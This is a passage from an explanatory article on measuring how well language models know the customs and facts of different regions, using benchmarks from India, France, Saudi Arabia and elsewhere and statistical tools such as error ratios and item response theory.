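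If Indian regions follow the same rule, differences in population may explain part of the default. Guessing by population would be reasonable if the user could be anyone in India, but it would still give many people in smaller regions the wrong answer. The Indian study compares models with random choice among the options, so it can't separate the effect of population from other causes.

Madhusudan and colleagues suggest three causes, which they didn't test: the large amount of Hindi text on the web, tokenizers that split less common Indian languages into more pieces, and the influence of Hindi media and Bollywood. Bollywood also fits the results poorly, because it is based in Mumbai, in the West, and models chose the West's answers least often. But its films are mostly in Hindi, so they could still favour northern customs.

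Mor-Lan and colleagues also found a possible reason for the long answers in the first task by comparing models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to respond helpfully to requests. Tuned models listed more valid answers per question. This partly explains why they covered countries that share a language more evenly, but it also led them to mention the American answer more often in other languages.

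### Ninety societies that look too similar

A more direct way to detect generic answers is to compare how much a model's answers vary from place to place with how much people's answers do. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling made this comparison for 90 societies in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (September 2026). Most of these societies are countries, so the study doesn't directly measure differences between regions within a country.

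The researchers used a survey in which more than 25,000 people rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviours with one of 10 situations, such as arguing at a party. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating that people in each society would give.

For each scenario, they calculated a compression ratio:

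compression ratio = spread of the model's estimates across societies / spread of the survey averages across societies

Spread here means the standard deviation, a measure of how far values typically are from their average. If the average ratings of a scenario in three societies are −1, 0 and +1, and a model estimates −0.4, 0 and +0.4, the ratio of the model's spread to the survey spread is 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the model's estimates vary as much as the survey averages.

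Averaged over the 150 scenarios, the ratio was between 0.43 and 0.49 for the four models. Survey averages vary partly by chance because each is based on a limited number of people, and correcting for this raised the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54. The models therefore made societies look about half as different as they are. The result held when the researchers reworded the question or used a scale from 0 to 100.

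The ratio measures only the size of the differences. In the example, a model that estimated +0.4, 0 and −0.4 would also have a ratio of 0.4 but would put the societies in the wrong order. Eriksson and colleagues therefore also checked whether the models gave higher estimates for societies that found a behaviour more acceptable. The average correlation between estimates and survey results across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33. It varied a lot by behaviour. For GPT-5, it was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking, perhaps because people write more about where kissing is frowned upon.

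The weak correlation is a bigger problem than the compression. Someone who knows little about how societies differ should keep their estimates close together, because large guesses in the wrong direction produce large errors. Squared error is smallest when the compression ratio is about equal to the correlation, and the models' estimates varied more than that. If GPT-5 puts two societies one point apart, the real difference in that direction is probably only about half a point, given its average correlation of 0.27 and average compression ratio of 0.49. Stretching the estimates to match the spread of the survey would make them less accurate, even though they would look more realistic.

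The models did much better within individual societies, where the correlation between their estimates and the survey results across the 150 scenarios averaged 0.83 to 0.87. They also spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than people did, so they don't compress all variation. Their ratings reflect distinctions that hold in many societies, such as that some behaviour is fine at a party but out of place at a funeral. A model could therefore do well in all 90 societies by giving nearly the same ratings for each.

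Such a list can even be closer to a society's average than individual residents' ratings are. Depending on the model, an average of 46% to 82% of a society's respondents gave ratings further from that average than the model's estimates were. The comparison favours the models, because respondents gave their own opinions rather than guessing the average. It still shows that a test taker can outscore many of a society's members while knowing little about what sets that society apart.

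When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. The fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The ratings were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, and the United States ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 on that comparison. A default can therefore reflect a model's estimates for a place more than the views of people who live there. The same may be true of the "Central Indian" default, although the answers in that test came from residents.

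The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of respondents in the average society were students. But students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its results. The comparison most relevant to regions is probably between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, whether prompted in English or Arabic. Regions of one country often share a language too, so models may also have trouble reproducing the differences between them.

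Compression also occurs on a very different task. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well four models predict people's life satisfaction from facts such as income, health and country. In the survey, after adjustment for the other facts, life satisfaction differed widely by country, from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. All four models substantially understated these differences. This comparison is also between countries, and life satisfaction is not cultural knowledge. For regions within a country, the closest evidence is GPT-4o's first comparison of the Indian answers, which found far more agreement than the two human checkers did, even though the model was given the residents' own words.

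### What an even score can show

The models' answers were about equally far from the residents' answers in all five regions. This even score can rule out one kind of imbalance, since INDICA would very probably have detected a gap if the models had known the customs of North India in detail and almost nothing about the East.

The scores can't show whether the models gave different answers for different regions. Suppose a model knows a share k of Central India's customs and gives the same answers for every other region. Two regions share an answer about 59% of the time, so its accuracy elsewhere would be about 0.59k, a gap of 0.41k. If it knew all of Central India's customs, the gap would be 41 points and easy to detect. But if it got only 20% of the Central Indian items fully right, the gap would be about 8 points. The gap in the study was smaller, at 3 to 5 points, but each regional score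 has a margin of error of about 4 points, so we can't be sure that the models did better than giving Central India's answers for every region. This calculation is rough because the 59% comes from a looser standard of agreement than the one for full marks.

Two further results would make it much easier to interpret scores that are even across regions, and researchers could probably calculate both from the data they already have. The first is accuracy on only the questions where the regions' answers differ, which would exclude the 260 that need no regional knowledge. The second is how often a model gives the same answer for two regions. Residents of two regions gave the same answer in 59% of comparisons. If a model did so in 90%, its scores could still be even, but it would be missing many of the differences between regions.

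## Measuring the gap between central and peripheral regions

Models scored almost evenly across the regions of India, but not across those of France. Luciole-23B, a French open model with 23 billion parameters, correctly answered 81.2% of questions about Île-de-France, the region around Paris, but only 65.0% of those about Centre-Val de Loire, which borders it. On Corsica, an island in the Mediterranean, it scored 77.6%. The scores don't simply fall with distance from Paris. Each region also had different questions, so some of the differences may have nothing to do with what the model knows.

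### How CARTE was made

The scores come from CARTE, the French benchmark, which has 2,991 questions on the 13 regions of European France and 141 on the country as a whole. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues collected documents from public institutions and had Gemini 3 Flash write multiple-choice questions from them. They told it to write 30 per document, name a place in each question, and take the wrong options from other French or European regions. One question is about which industry was over-represented among mid-sized firms around Oyonnax in 2011 (plastics). A resident might know this from working there, but many questions are closer to a regional planning report than to daily life.

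The researchers then checked the 4,354 questions in four stages:

1. Two volunteers reviewed 1,092 of them and could look up the answers. They judged 970 correct, 79 incorrect and 43 uncertain. A common complaint was that a question filed under one region really concerned all of France.
2. Claude Opus 5 screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts and comments as a guide, and rewrote some of them. This left 3,173.
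3. The researchers gave these to 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.
4. Volunteers looked again at the 190 questions that fewer than 10% of the models had answered correctly. They removed 41, mostly because official statistics conflicted or more than one answer was defensible.

Luciole-23B scored highest of the 32 open models when the prompt contained no worked examples. The table gives its accuracy for each region, with a 95% margin of error calculated from the number of items.

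| Region | Items | Accuracy | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 81.6% | ±5.5 |
| Île-de-France | 324 | 81.2% | ±4.3 |
| Brittany | 200 | 79.0% | ±5.6 |
| Corsica | 107 | 77.6% | ±7.9 |
| Grand Est | 246 | 77.2% | ±5.2 |
| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 76.1% | ±4.6 |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 74.2% | ±5.5 |
| Normandy | 204 | 73.0% | ±6.1 |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 72.9% | ±4.8 |
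| Occitanie | 212 | 72.2% | ±6.0 |
| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 72.2% | ±7.3 |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 70.1% | ±4.9 |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 65.0% | ±8.0 |

### The difference between two regions

The simplest measure is the plain difference in accuracy. For two regions with accuracies p₁ and p₂, on n₁ and n₂ items, its 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

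Luciole-23B scores 16.2 points higher on questions about Île-de-France than on those about Centre-Val de Loire, give or take 9, so the gap on similar questions is probably between 7 and 25 points. The gap between Île-de-France and Corsica is 3.6 points, also give or take 9. That interval runs from −5 to 13, so the model may do as well on Corsica as on Île-de-France, or slightly better.

The formula treats every item as an independent draw, which makes the margin too narrow here. At 30 questions per document, the 4,354 original questions would have come from about 145 documents, and the 137 on Centre-Val de Loire could come from a handful. A model that knows little about the subject of one document will probably miss several of its questions. If each document supplied m of the final items, and results on any two items from the same document have a correlation of ρ, the margin grows by a factor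 of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With about 22 items per document, a correlation of only 0.05 would widen the margin on the 16.2-point gap from 9 points to 13. With a correlation above about 0.11, the interval would include zero. Nobody has published the correlation, but researchers could estimate it by recording which document each item came from.

Correcting for lucky guesses among the four real answers would widen the gap from 16.2 to 21.6 points.

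### Range and standard deviation

The gap between two regions depends on which two are compared. The range, which is the best score minus the worst, avoids this choice, and for Luciole-23B it is 16.6 points. But the range is based on only the two most extreme scores, and regions with few items are the most likely to have extreme scores by chance. Even if Luciole-23B knew all 13 regions equally well, we would still expect a range of about 10 points, given the number of items for each region.

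Regional scores can be misleading when they rest on few questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) tested the 70-billion-parameter model Swallow on yokai, the supernatural beings of Japanese folklore. Its scores ranged from 40% on Okinawa to 79% on Kyushu, the two regions with the fewest questions (15 and 19). The paper suggests that Okinawa's separate history, including its time as the Ryukyu Kingdom, may explain the low score. That may be right, but with six correct answers out of 15, the model's true accuracy could be anywhere between about 20% and 64%. It scored 60% on Tohoku, which had 190 questions, so it may know Okinawa's yokai no worse than Tohoku's.

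The standard deviation uses every region and is less sensitive to one odd result. Across the French regions it is 4.6 points, and chance alone would produce about 3.0. The two sources of variation add up as squares, so the real spread is roughly

√(4.6² − 3.0²) ≈ 3.5 points

Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all the differences. A chi-square test on the 13 scores gives about 28, above the 5% significance threshold of 21, although this test also ignores the shared documents. The standard deviation does not show which regions are ahead, since it would be the same if Île-de-France and Centre-Val de Loire swapped scores.

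### The ratio of error rates

Luciole-23B gets 35.0% of the items on Centre-Val de Loire wrong and 18.8% of those on Île-de-France, so its error rate is 1.9 times as high for Centre-Val de Loire, with an interval from 1.3 to 2.6. For someone relying on the model's answers, this ratio can be more informative than the difference in percentage points, because a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96% is only two points but doubles the error rate.

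One measure can also show a gap shrinking while the other shows it growing. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash scored 96.4% on Île-de-France and 89.9% on Centre-Val de Loire. The difference is only 6.5 points, much smaller than Luciole-23B's, but the error ratio is 2.8. This doesn't show that Gemini is more uneven, because the questions changed between versions and a ratio built on so few errors is very uncertain. But a researcher could describe the same pair of results as a smaller gap or a larger one, and so should publish both accuracies.

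### A regression with all the models

A regression can use the answers of all 32 models at once. One common version predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where the odds are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong:

log odds = ability of the model + effect of the region − difficulty of the item

This separates the region's effect from the model's general ability, and it works better than subtracting percentages when some models score close to 100%. However, each item belongs to only one region, so raising a region's effect and the difficulty of all its items by one leaves the predictions unchanged. To get an estimate, researchers usually assume that item difficulties average zero within each region. The estimated region effect then includes any tendency for that region's questions to be harder. Item response models have the same problem.

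Using 32 models also adds less information than it seems to, because their 4,384 answers about Centre-Val de Loire were all to the same 137 questions. On average, the models scored 63.5% on Île-de-France and 51.7% on Centre-Val de Loire, a gap of 11.9 points when calculated from unrounded scores. If we treated all their answers as independent, the margin of error would be under 2 points, but the questions vary so much in difficulty that the real margin is probably about 5. The regression therefore needs a random effect for questions, a term that accounts for their repeated use.

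### What "peripheral" means in France

Five regions border Île-de-France: Hauts-de-France, Grand Est, Bourgogne-Franche-Comté, Centre-Val de Loire and Normandy. Luciole-23B scored 74.4% on their combined items and 74.1% on those of the seven regions further away, so distance from the capital, at least measured this way, made almost no difference.

Île-de-France's score is 7.0 points (±4.6) above that of the other 12 regions combined. This is some evidence of a gap between the capital's region and the rest of the country, but not of a steady decline towards the edges. Similarly, in Indonesia, GPT-4 did better on remote Papua than on East Java.

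Other definitions of "peripheral" don't explain the ranking any better. Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur includes Marseille, one of the country's largest cities, and has the most items in the benchmark, but it came second to last. Hauts-de-France, with 190 items, came first. Regions with a well-known identity of their own, such as Brittany and Corsica, did fairly well. One guess is that people write about them as regions, while someone writing about Chambord, a famous château in Centre-Val de Loire, may never mention the region's official name.

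The choice of documents may also partly explain Centre-Val de Loire's low score. The region's châteaux are among the best-documented buildings in France, but only 16 of its 137 items are about history and heritage.

### Giving every region the same mix of topics

Question topics differ a lot between the regions. Demography makes up 15% of the items on Centre-Val de Loire but only 5% of those on Île-de-France, while history and culture together make up 24% of the items on Centre-Val de Loire and 48% of those on Île-de-France. If some topics are harder than others, a model will score lower on the region with more questions on the hard topics, even if it knows both regions equally well.

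The best correction would use the model's score on every topic within every region and give each topic the same weight everywhere. These scores are not published, and many would be useless anyway, since Centre-Val de Loire has only one item on agriculture. We can instead calculate what Luciole-23B would score on a region's mix of topics if it did as well on each topic as it does across the whole benchmark:

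expected score = sum over topics of (share of the region's items × overall score on the topic)

This gives 76.7% for Île-de-France and 73.9% for Centre-Val de Loire. The mix of topics therefore explains about 2.8 of the 16.2 points, and 13.4 remain. The next table breaks down the 2.8 points by topic. An effect is positive if the topic widens the gap in favour of Île-de-France.

| Topic | Île-de-France, share of items | Centre-Val de Loire, share of items | Luciole-23B's overall score | Effect on the gap, in points |
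|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demography | 5% | 15% | 64.2% | +1.2 |
| Institutions | 13% | 4% | 86.4% | +1.0 |
| Transport | 1% | 9% | 67.2% | +0.7 |
| Culture and traditions | 23% | 12% | 79.6% | +0.4 |
| Society | 10% | 7% | 83.2% | +0.3 |
| Economy | 8% | 13% | 70.4% | +0.3 |
| Language | 6% | 15% | 78.7% | −0.3 |
| History and heritage | 25% | 12% | 70.5% | −0.7 |
| Four other topics | 8% | 12% | 76.3% to 77.9% | −0.1 |

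Demography questions lower Centre-Val de Loire's score because demography is Luciole-23B's worst topic. The large share of history and culture questions for Île-de-France has little effect on its score, because culture is easier than average and history is harder. Île-de-France benefits more from its many questions about institutions, the model's best topic. Some of these may test general knowledge of how France is governed, since many national bodies are in Paris. Luciole-23B scored 88.7% on the items about France as a whole.

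For Corsica, the correction goes the other way. It has one demography item and many on culture, language and the environment, so its mix of items is the easiest of all, with an expected score of 78.0%. Adjusting for this widens its gap with Île-de-France from 3.6 to 4.9 points, and Corsica drops from fourth place to sixth.

The calculation assumes that each topic is equally hard in every region, but results on the language questions show that this can be badly wrong. The benchmark includes 220 questions about regional words, expressions and grammar. Luciole-23B correctly answered all 18 for Corsica, 13 of 17 for Île-de-France, and 8 of 17 for Centre-Val de Loire. Other models showed a similar pattern. Gemma-3-12B, for example, scored 89%, 76% and 29% on the same three sets. Perhaps an expression borrowed from Corsican is easy to recognise because it looks so unlike standard French, while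 the French of the Loire differs from it less obviously.

Leaving these questions out changes the comparison:

| Region | All items | Without the regional language items |
|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France | 81.2% | 81.4% |
| Corsica | 77.6% | 73.0% |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 65.0% | 67.5% |

The gap between Île-de-France and Centre-Val de Loire shrinks to 13.9 points, while the gap between Île-de-France and Corsica grows to 8.4, with a margin of about 10. Corsica's place near the top therefore depends heavily on 18 questions. Corsica is still not clearly behind Île-de-France, but it is no longer clearly ahead of Centre-Val de Loire.

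### Does a shared ranking reflect training text?

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues divided the 32 open models into 12 made specifically for French, 6 European multilingual ones and 14 general ones. They found that the regions ranked in much the same order in all three groups, and concluded that this order reflects how well the training text covers each region.

The correlations between the groups' average regional scores range from 0.89 to 0.94, and the same five regions score highest in each group: Île-de-France, Corsica, Grand Est, Brittany and Hauts-de-France. The order is less stable at the bottom, where Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, Centre-Val de Loire and Occitanie each come last in one group. The similarity between groups rules out a few unusual models as the source of the pattern.

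But all the models answered the same questions, so they would also rank the regions the same way if the questions about some regions were harder. Suppose every model knows half of the facts about two regions. When a model doesn't know an answer about the first region, it can always rule out two implausible options, so it guesses between the other two and scores 75% overall. For the second region, it can't rule out any, so it guesses among all four and scores 62.5%. All the models would then show a gap of 12.5 points between two regions they know equally well.

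Differences in test difficulty can look like gaps in regional knowledge, as a comparison between whole countries suggests. *EuraGovExam* (2026) tested 28 models on civil service exam questions, presented as images, and found a consistent ranking: Taiwan averaged 57%, the European Union 52%, South Korea 42%, India 38% and Japan 35%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 96.1% on the Taiwanese questions and 31.3% on the Japanese ones. Japan has plenty of written text, so its low scores are much more likely to reflect exam papers that were harder to answer or to read from an image.

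Both explanations could be partly right for France. Since different web collections tend to contain the same facts, uneven training text would also produce a shared ranking. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to change the training text while keeping the questions the same, as happened when further training on Basque text narrowed the gap in Llama 2's scores. For models with open training data, they could also count how many training documents contain each answer.

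The ranking of regions can vary by model. *SaudiCulture* (Ayash, Alhuzali and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on five regions of Saudi Arabia, with 54 to 86 questions on each region. GPT-4 did best on the West (66%) and worst on the North (36%), and scored 51% on the Centre, which includes the capital, Riyadh. Among Arabic models, FANAR did best on the North and AceGPT did worst on the West. The researchers link the West's generally good results to the pilgrims and visitors who come to Mecca and Medina, so a region can also be central because many people travel there.

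However, these figures are too weak to support a firm ranking. With so few questions, each regional score has a margin of error of about 9 to 13 points, so the models may disagree partly by chance. The results table also contains errors. It gives GPT-4 a score of 77% on six questions about the West that have several correct answers, but the nearest possible scores are 67% and 83%. That row is identical to another one, so it is probably a copying error. GPT-4's 30-point gap between the West and the North exceeds the margin of error, but we can't tell from the study whether the northern questions were harder.

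### Larger models and regional gaps

Very weak models have small regional gaps because they answer few questions correctly about any region. On the French benchmark, the average gap between Île-de-France and Centre-Val de Loire is 16.3 points for the 15 models that scored above 60% and 3.3 points for the ten that scored below 50%. An average over all 32 models therefore understates the gap in the models that people are most likely to use.

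The Luciole family shows what happens across three sizes:

| Parameters | Île-de-France | Centre-Val de Loire | Corsica | Gap between the first two | Ratio of their error rates | Standard deviation over 13 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 45.7% | 47.4% | 49.5% | −1.7 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 8 billion | 80.2% | 59.1% | 77.6% | 21.1 | 2.1 | 5.9 |
| 23 billion | 81.2% | 65.0% | 77.6% | 16.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 |

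Between the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, scores rose by 34.5 points on Île-de-France and 11.7 on Centre-Val de Loire. Between the 8-billion-parameter model and the largest, they rose by only 1.0 point on Île-de-France and 5.9 on Centre-Val de Loire. This fits the S-shaped curve for rare and common topics, but the later gains are small enough that they could be due to chance, and three models are too few to establish a curve.

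The standard deviation of regional scores is nearly the same for the smallest and largest models, but for different reasons. Chance alone would give the smallest model a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. That model also chose option B for 55% of the questions, although B was correct for only 21%. It would therefore score higher on a region where B happened to be correct more often, which could be mistaken for greater knowledge of that region. Researchers should check for this bias before they interpret the regional scores of any weak model.

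### When a Gemini model answers Gemini's questions

Of the three commercial models that Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 95% of the questions right, but they didn't publish its scores by region. It may have had an advantage because an earlier model in the same family, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the questions. The two were probably trained on much of the same text and may favor the same answers. If Gemini 3 Flash misread a document and the checks missed it, a related model might give the same wrong answer and get credit for it, while other models would lose a point for the right one.

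Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions from documents, but it scored 91.9% on the earlier version when it had to answer without them. Its regional scores ranged from 83.9% on Pays de la Loire to 98.8% on Corsica, so results for different regions can differ clearly even when the overall score is high.

Even without any advantage from a shared family, Gemini 3.8 Flash's 95% score would be weak evidence that it knows all regions equally well. If it made its errors in the same proportions as Luciole-23B, it would get about 7.2% of the questions on Centre-Val de Loire wrong and 3.9% of those on Île-de-France. The error ratio would still be 1.9, but the difference would be only 3.3 points, with a margin of error of almost 5 points, so the benchmark couldn't distinguish it from zero. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need roughly 750 independent questions on each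 of the two regions, or a harder set of questions.

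## Checking whether a gap comes from the questions

A larger benchmark can measure a regional gap more precisely, but it can't show whether the gap comes from the model or from the questions. For example, models seem to know Africa better than Europe on TriviaRoomQA, a set of 8,640 four-option quiz questions in French. Mosolova and Seddah (2026) tested 30 open models on it in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. On average, the models got about 58% of the 341 questions on Africa right and about 51% of the 4,288 on Europe, and 29 of the 30 did better on Africa. The source of a gap between regions of one country can be just as unclear.

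Mosolova and Seddah attribute part of the result to the topics. The African questions include subjects as famous as Ancient Egypt and major cities, while the European ones include French cheeses, Belgian beers and half-forgotten comedians. People who write quizzes for a French audience can probably think of many obscure questions about Europe, but mostly questions on famous subjects about Africa. Similarly, a benchmark written entirely by people who live in the capital could make the capital seem less well known than it is.

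The labels add some uncertainty. A language model assigned each question to a continent, and two people who checked 100 questions found 92% of the labels correct. That is good overall, but a few errors can distort a small group. If the model had mislabelled 1% of the European questions as African, those questions would make up about an eighth of the African set.

Mosolova and Seddah asked five French speakers to answer the questions on 12 topics, the six where models had scored highest and the six where they had scored lowest. Models scored higher than people on the first six, which included city nicknames and Alan Turing, but lower on the other six, which included French cheeses and the tennis player John McEnroe. On those last six, models stayed close to chance even on questions marked as easy, while people's scores fell gradually from easy to hard.

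Selecting the models' best and worst topics exaggerates the contrast. The pilot also doesn't report people's scores by continent, so it can't show whether the African questions were easier for people too.

### Why hard items look like missing knowledge

Item response theory, which test developers use for school exams, describes the chance that a test taker answers an item correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

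Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty on the same scale, and a is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong test takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. With a = 1, the chance is 73% for a test taker one unit above the item's difficulty and 27% for one a unit below. With a = 2, the chances are 88% and 12%. For multiple-choice items, researchers often add a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

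Suppose a model scores 73% on items about region A and 50% on items about region B, and a = 1 throughout. Two explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Ability on A | Difficulty of A's items | Ability on B | Difficulty of B's items | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's items are harder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% and 50% |
| The model knows B less well | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73% and 50% |

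The score depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so no statistical method can choose between the two rows from these answers alone. The same was true of a regression on the French scores. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fixes the scale by setting the average ability to zero. This is harmless if each model has a single ability, but if each model has a separate ability for each region, the choice of zero points determines the size of the gap.

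Testing more models doesn't show whether a gap comes from the questions, for the same reason that a shared ranking of the French regions couldn't. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes a way to put separate sets of items on one difficulty scale by having the same models answer all of them. This works if each model is equally able on every set, but a study of regional gaps can't assume that.

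Comparing scores between two regions requires something that links them. This could be a group of test takers who know both regions equally well, such as people who have lived for years in each, or matched items, which ask the same thing about every region. Madhusudan and colleagues asked the same questions in all five Indian regions, so their regional scores are easier to compare than those from France, where each region had its own questions. But even matched items may differ in difficulty if one region's custom is easier to guess.

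Differences between models are easier to interpret because difficulty cancels out when two models answer the same questions. If one model loses 5 points between A and B and another loses 30, the extra 25 points must come from the models or from how the researchers ran them.

### Japanese exams shown as images

Such a comparison helps explain Gemini 3 Pro's scores on the civil service exams in EuraGovExam, which were 96.1% for Taiwan and 31.3% for Japan. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 95.5% and 87.6% on the same two sets, and GPT-5 scored 94.8% and 87.5%. So the Japanese exams were not too hard for a good model, and Google's newer model is unlikely to contain so much less of the knowledge they test than its predecessor.

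The way the models took the test is a more likely cause. They saw each question only as an image, and the Japanese papers include vertical text and small pronunciation marks beside the characters. Each model also had to end with its answer in a fixed format, within a length limit, or the scoring program marked the answer wrong.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's results suggest that the scoring mattered. It scored 73.3% on Taiwan but only 7.1% on Japan. Always picking an option at random would give 20% to 25%, so many of its answers on Japan were probably missing or in the wrong form.

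Researchers could check whether the gap between Taiwan and Japan comes from the questions by counting the unreadable answers for each country and then giving the models the same questions as typed text. If the gap nearly disappeared, it would be an artefact of the dataset rather than evidence of a difference in knowledge, but it would still matter to anyone who wants a model to read Japanese documents. *EuraGovExam* proposes the typed version as future work and acknowledges that the exams differ in subject and difficulty. The Indian and Japanese exams had the lowest average scores, but the models may have struggled with them for different reasons, because 30 of the 50 questions that every model missed were Indian and only 6 were Japanese.

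### Comparing the model with each region's residents

If we assume that people everywhere know their own region about equally well, we can use residents' scores to compare how hard the questions are across regions. If residents of region B score lower on questions about B than residents of region A score on questions about A, the questions about B are probably harder.

It is best to compare scores as log odds, because a difference of 10 points means more near 100% than near 50%. The adjusted gap is

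adjusted gap = (model's log odds on A − model's log odds on B) − (A residents' log odds on A − B residents' log odds on B)

Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about region A and 60% on questions about region B. Its log odds are 1.39 and 0.41, a gap of 0.98. Residents of A score 90% on the questions about their region and residents of B score 80% on theirs, so their log odds are 2.20 and 1.39, a gap of 0.81. Subtracting the residents' gap from the model's leaves 0.17, so most of the model's apparent weakness on B comes from harder questions. If both groups of residents had scored 90%, the model's whole gap would remain.

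The assumption can fail if residents of B moved there more recently, or if the researchers recruited students in one region and retired people in the other. It also fails for items that residents have no reason to know. If few people in Centre-Val de Loire know how many of its firms are in a given industry, their low score is weak evidence of how hard the item is for a model trained on the report. The comparison works best for everyday practices, and the groups should be similar in age, schooling and length of residence.

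Simulating the residents with models would be cheaper but unreliable. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports that models reproduce how difficult questions are for people much better in some subjects than in others. On a Brazilian school exam with 1,031 questions, ten models consistently underestimated how difficult the questions were for people.

### Items that work differently for different groups

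An item shows differential item functioning when people from two groups who know the subject equally well have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose residents of two towns in the same region take a 21-item test about the region. To check one item, researchers group people by their scores on the other 20. In this invented example, the item is harder for people from the second town:

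| Score on the other 20 items | Town 1, correct on this item | Town 2, correct on this item |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | 38% | 18% |
| 10 to 14 | 62% | 38% |
| 15 to 20 | 82% | 62% |

In each row, the log odds for the two towns differ by about 1, so the item is about one unit harder for residents of the second town than for equally knowledgeable residents of the first. Perhaps only the first town has the custom, and the item should name that town instead of the region. If people in the second town simply knew less about the region, more of them would be in the top row, but the percentages within each row would be about the same for both towns.

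The method depends on the other 20 items being fair to both towns. If most of them favoured the first town, people with the same score would not know the region equally well. Researchers therefore often match people on anchor items, which they have reason to think are equally hard for both groups.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 models the same maths problems in 11 languages and used anchors to compare the translations. Their anchors were the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking changed least. Of the remaining problems, 48.3% were significantly easier or harder than in English, even after allowing for the overall difficulty of each language. On a broader knowledge test, the figure was 31.8%. Even a careful translation can therefore change which questions are hard, so a regional comparison should use one language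 for all regions or allow for the change.

An item can work differently for two groups and still be a good item. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 items from American school tests and found that many of the words linked to such differences came from topics the tests were meant to cover. In a regional benchmark, an item that residents find easy and equally well-educated outsiders find hard usually works as intended. Comparing residents with models in the same way could identify items that depend on lived experience.

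Differential item functioning compares two groups of test takers on the same item, while a regional gap compares one test taker on different items, so the method can't show whether a model's gap between A and B is real. Estimates for single items also need many test takers, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that there are often few models relative to the number of items. If half of 32 models answer an item correctly, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points.

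### Wrong options that give the answer away

If the wrong options for one region are less convincing, a model will guess better there, which can create a gap between regions it knows equally well. To check for this, researchers hide the question and show only the options, in random order. If models score near chance for every region, the options contain few clues to the answer. If they score 45% for region A and 27% for region B, part of the gap probably comes from the options.

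Multiple-choice options can reveal the correct answer even without the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions where chance is 25%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version for which GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, it scored 41%, where chance is 10%. It scored 61% on a version of MMLU for which a language model had written all the questions and options from documents. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the French regional questions in much the same way, so they particularly need to be tested with the options alone.

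These figures show how many hints the options contain, not how much an ordinary model uses them. Without the special training, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. Researchers should therefore run the check on the models they are testing as well as on a specially trained one.

A model can also use knowledge to score well without seeing the question. If the options are four local dances, it may work out what the question must be and then answer it. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) ask the model to guess the hidden question. They count an item as having a shortcut only if the model picks the right option but guesses the wrong question.

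For France, this check would be most useful on the Corsican language items, where a model may only need to recognise which option looks Corsican.

Researchers can also remove the multiple-choice options and mark free answers. Chandak and colleagues had a second model compare each free answer with the accepted one. On maths problems, where a program could check the result, the second model's marks agreed almost perfectly with the true marks, while multiple-choice marks agreed only weakly. Customs are harder to mark, as the partly correct answers in the Indian study show.

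The question format can also greatly affect a model's score. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. The open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 89.9% on the multiple-choice version, but when it gave open-ended answers to 59 of the questions, people judged only 3.4% of them fully correct. The second figure is based on a strict standard and fewer questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

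### Errors in the answer key

A model loses points when it gives the right answer but the answer key is wrong. If a model correctly answers 80% of the questions about each of two regions, and the key is wrong for 2% of one region's questions and 12% of the other's, it will score about 78% and 70%. For the French benchmark, a regional breakdown of the questions that volunteers judged incorrect would show whether the error rate was similar everywhere.

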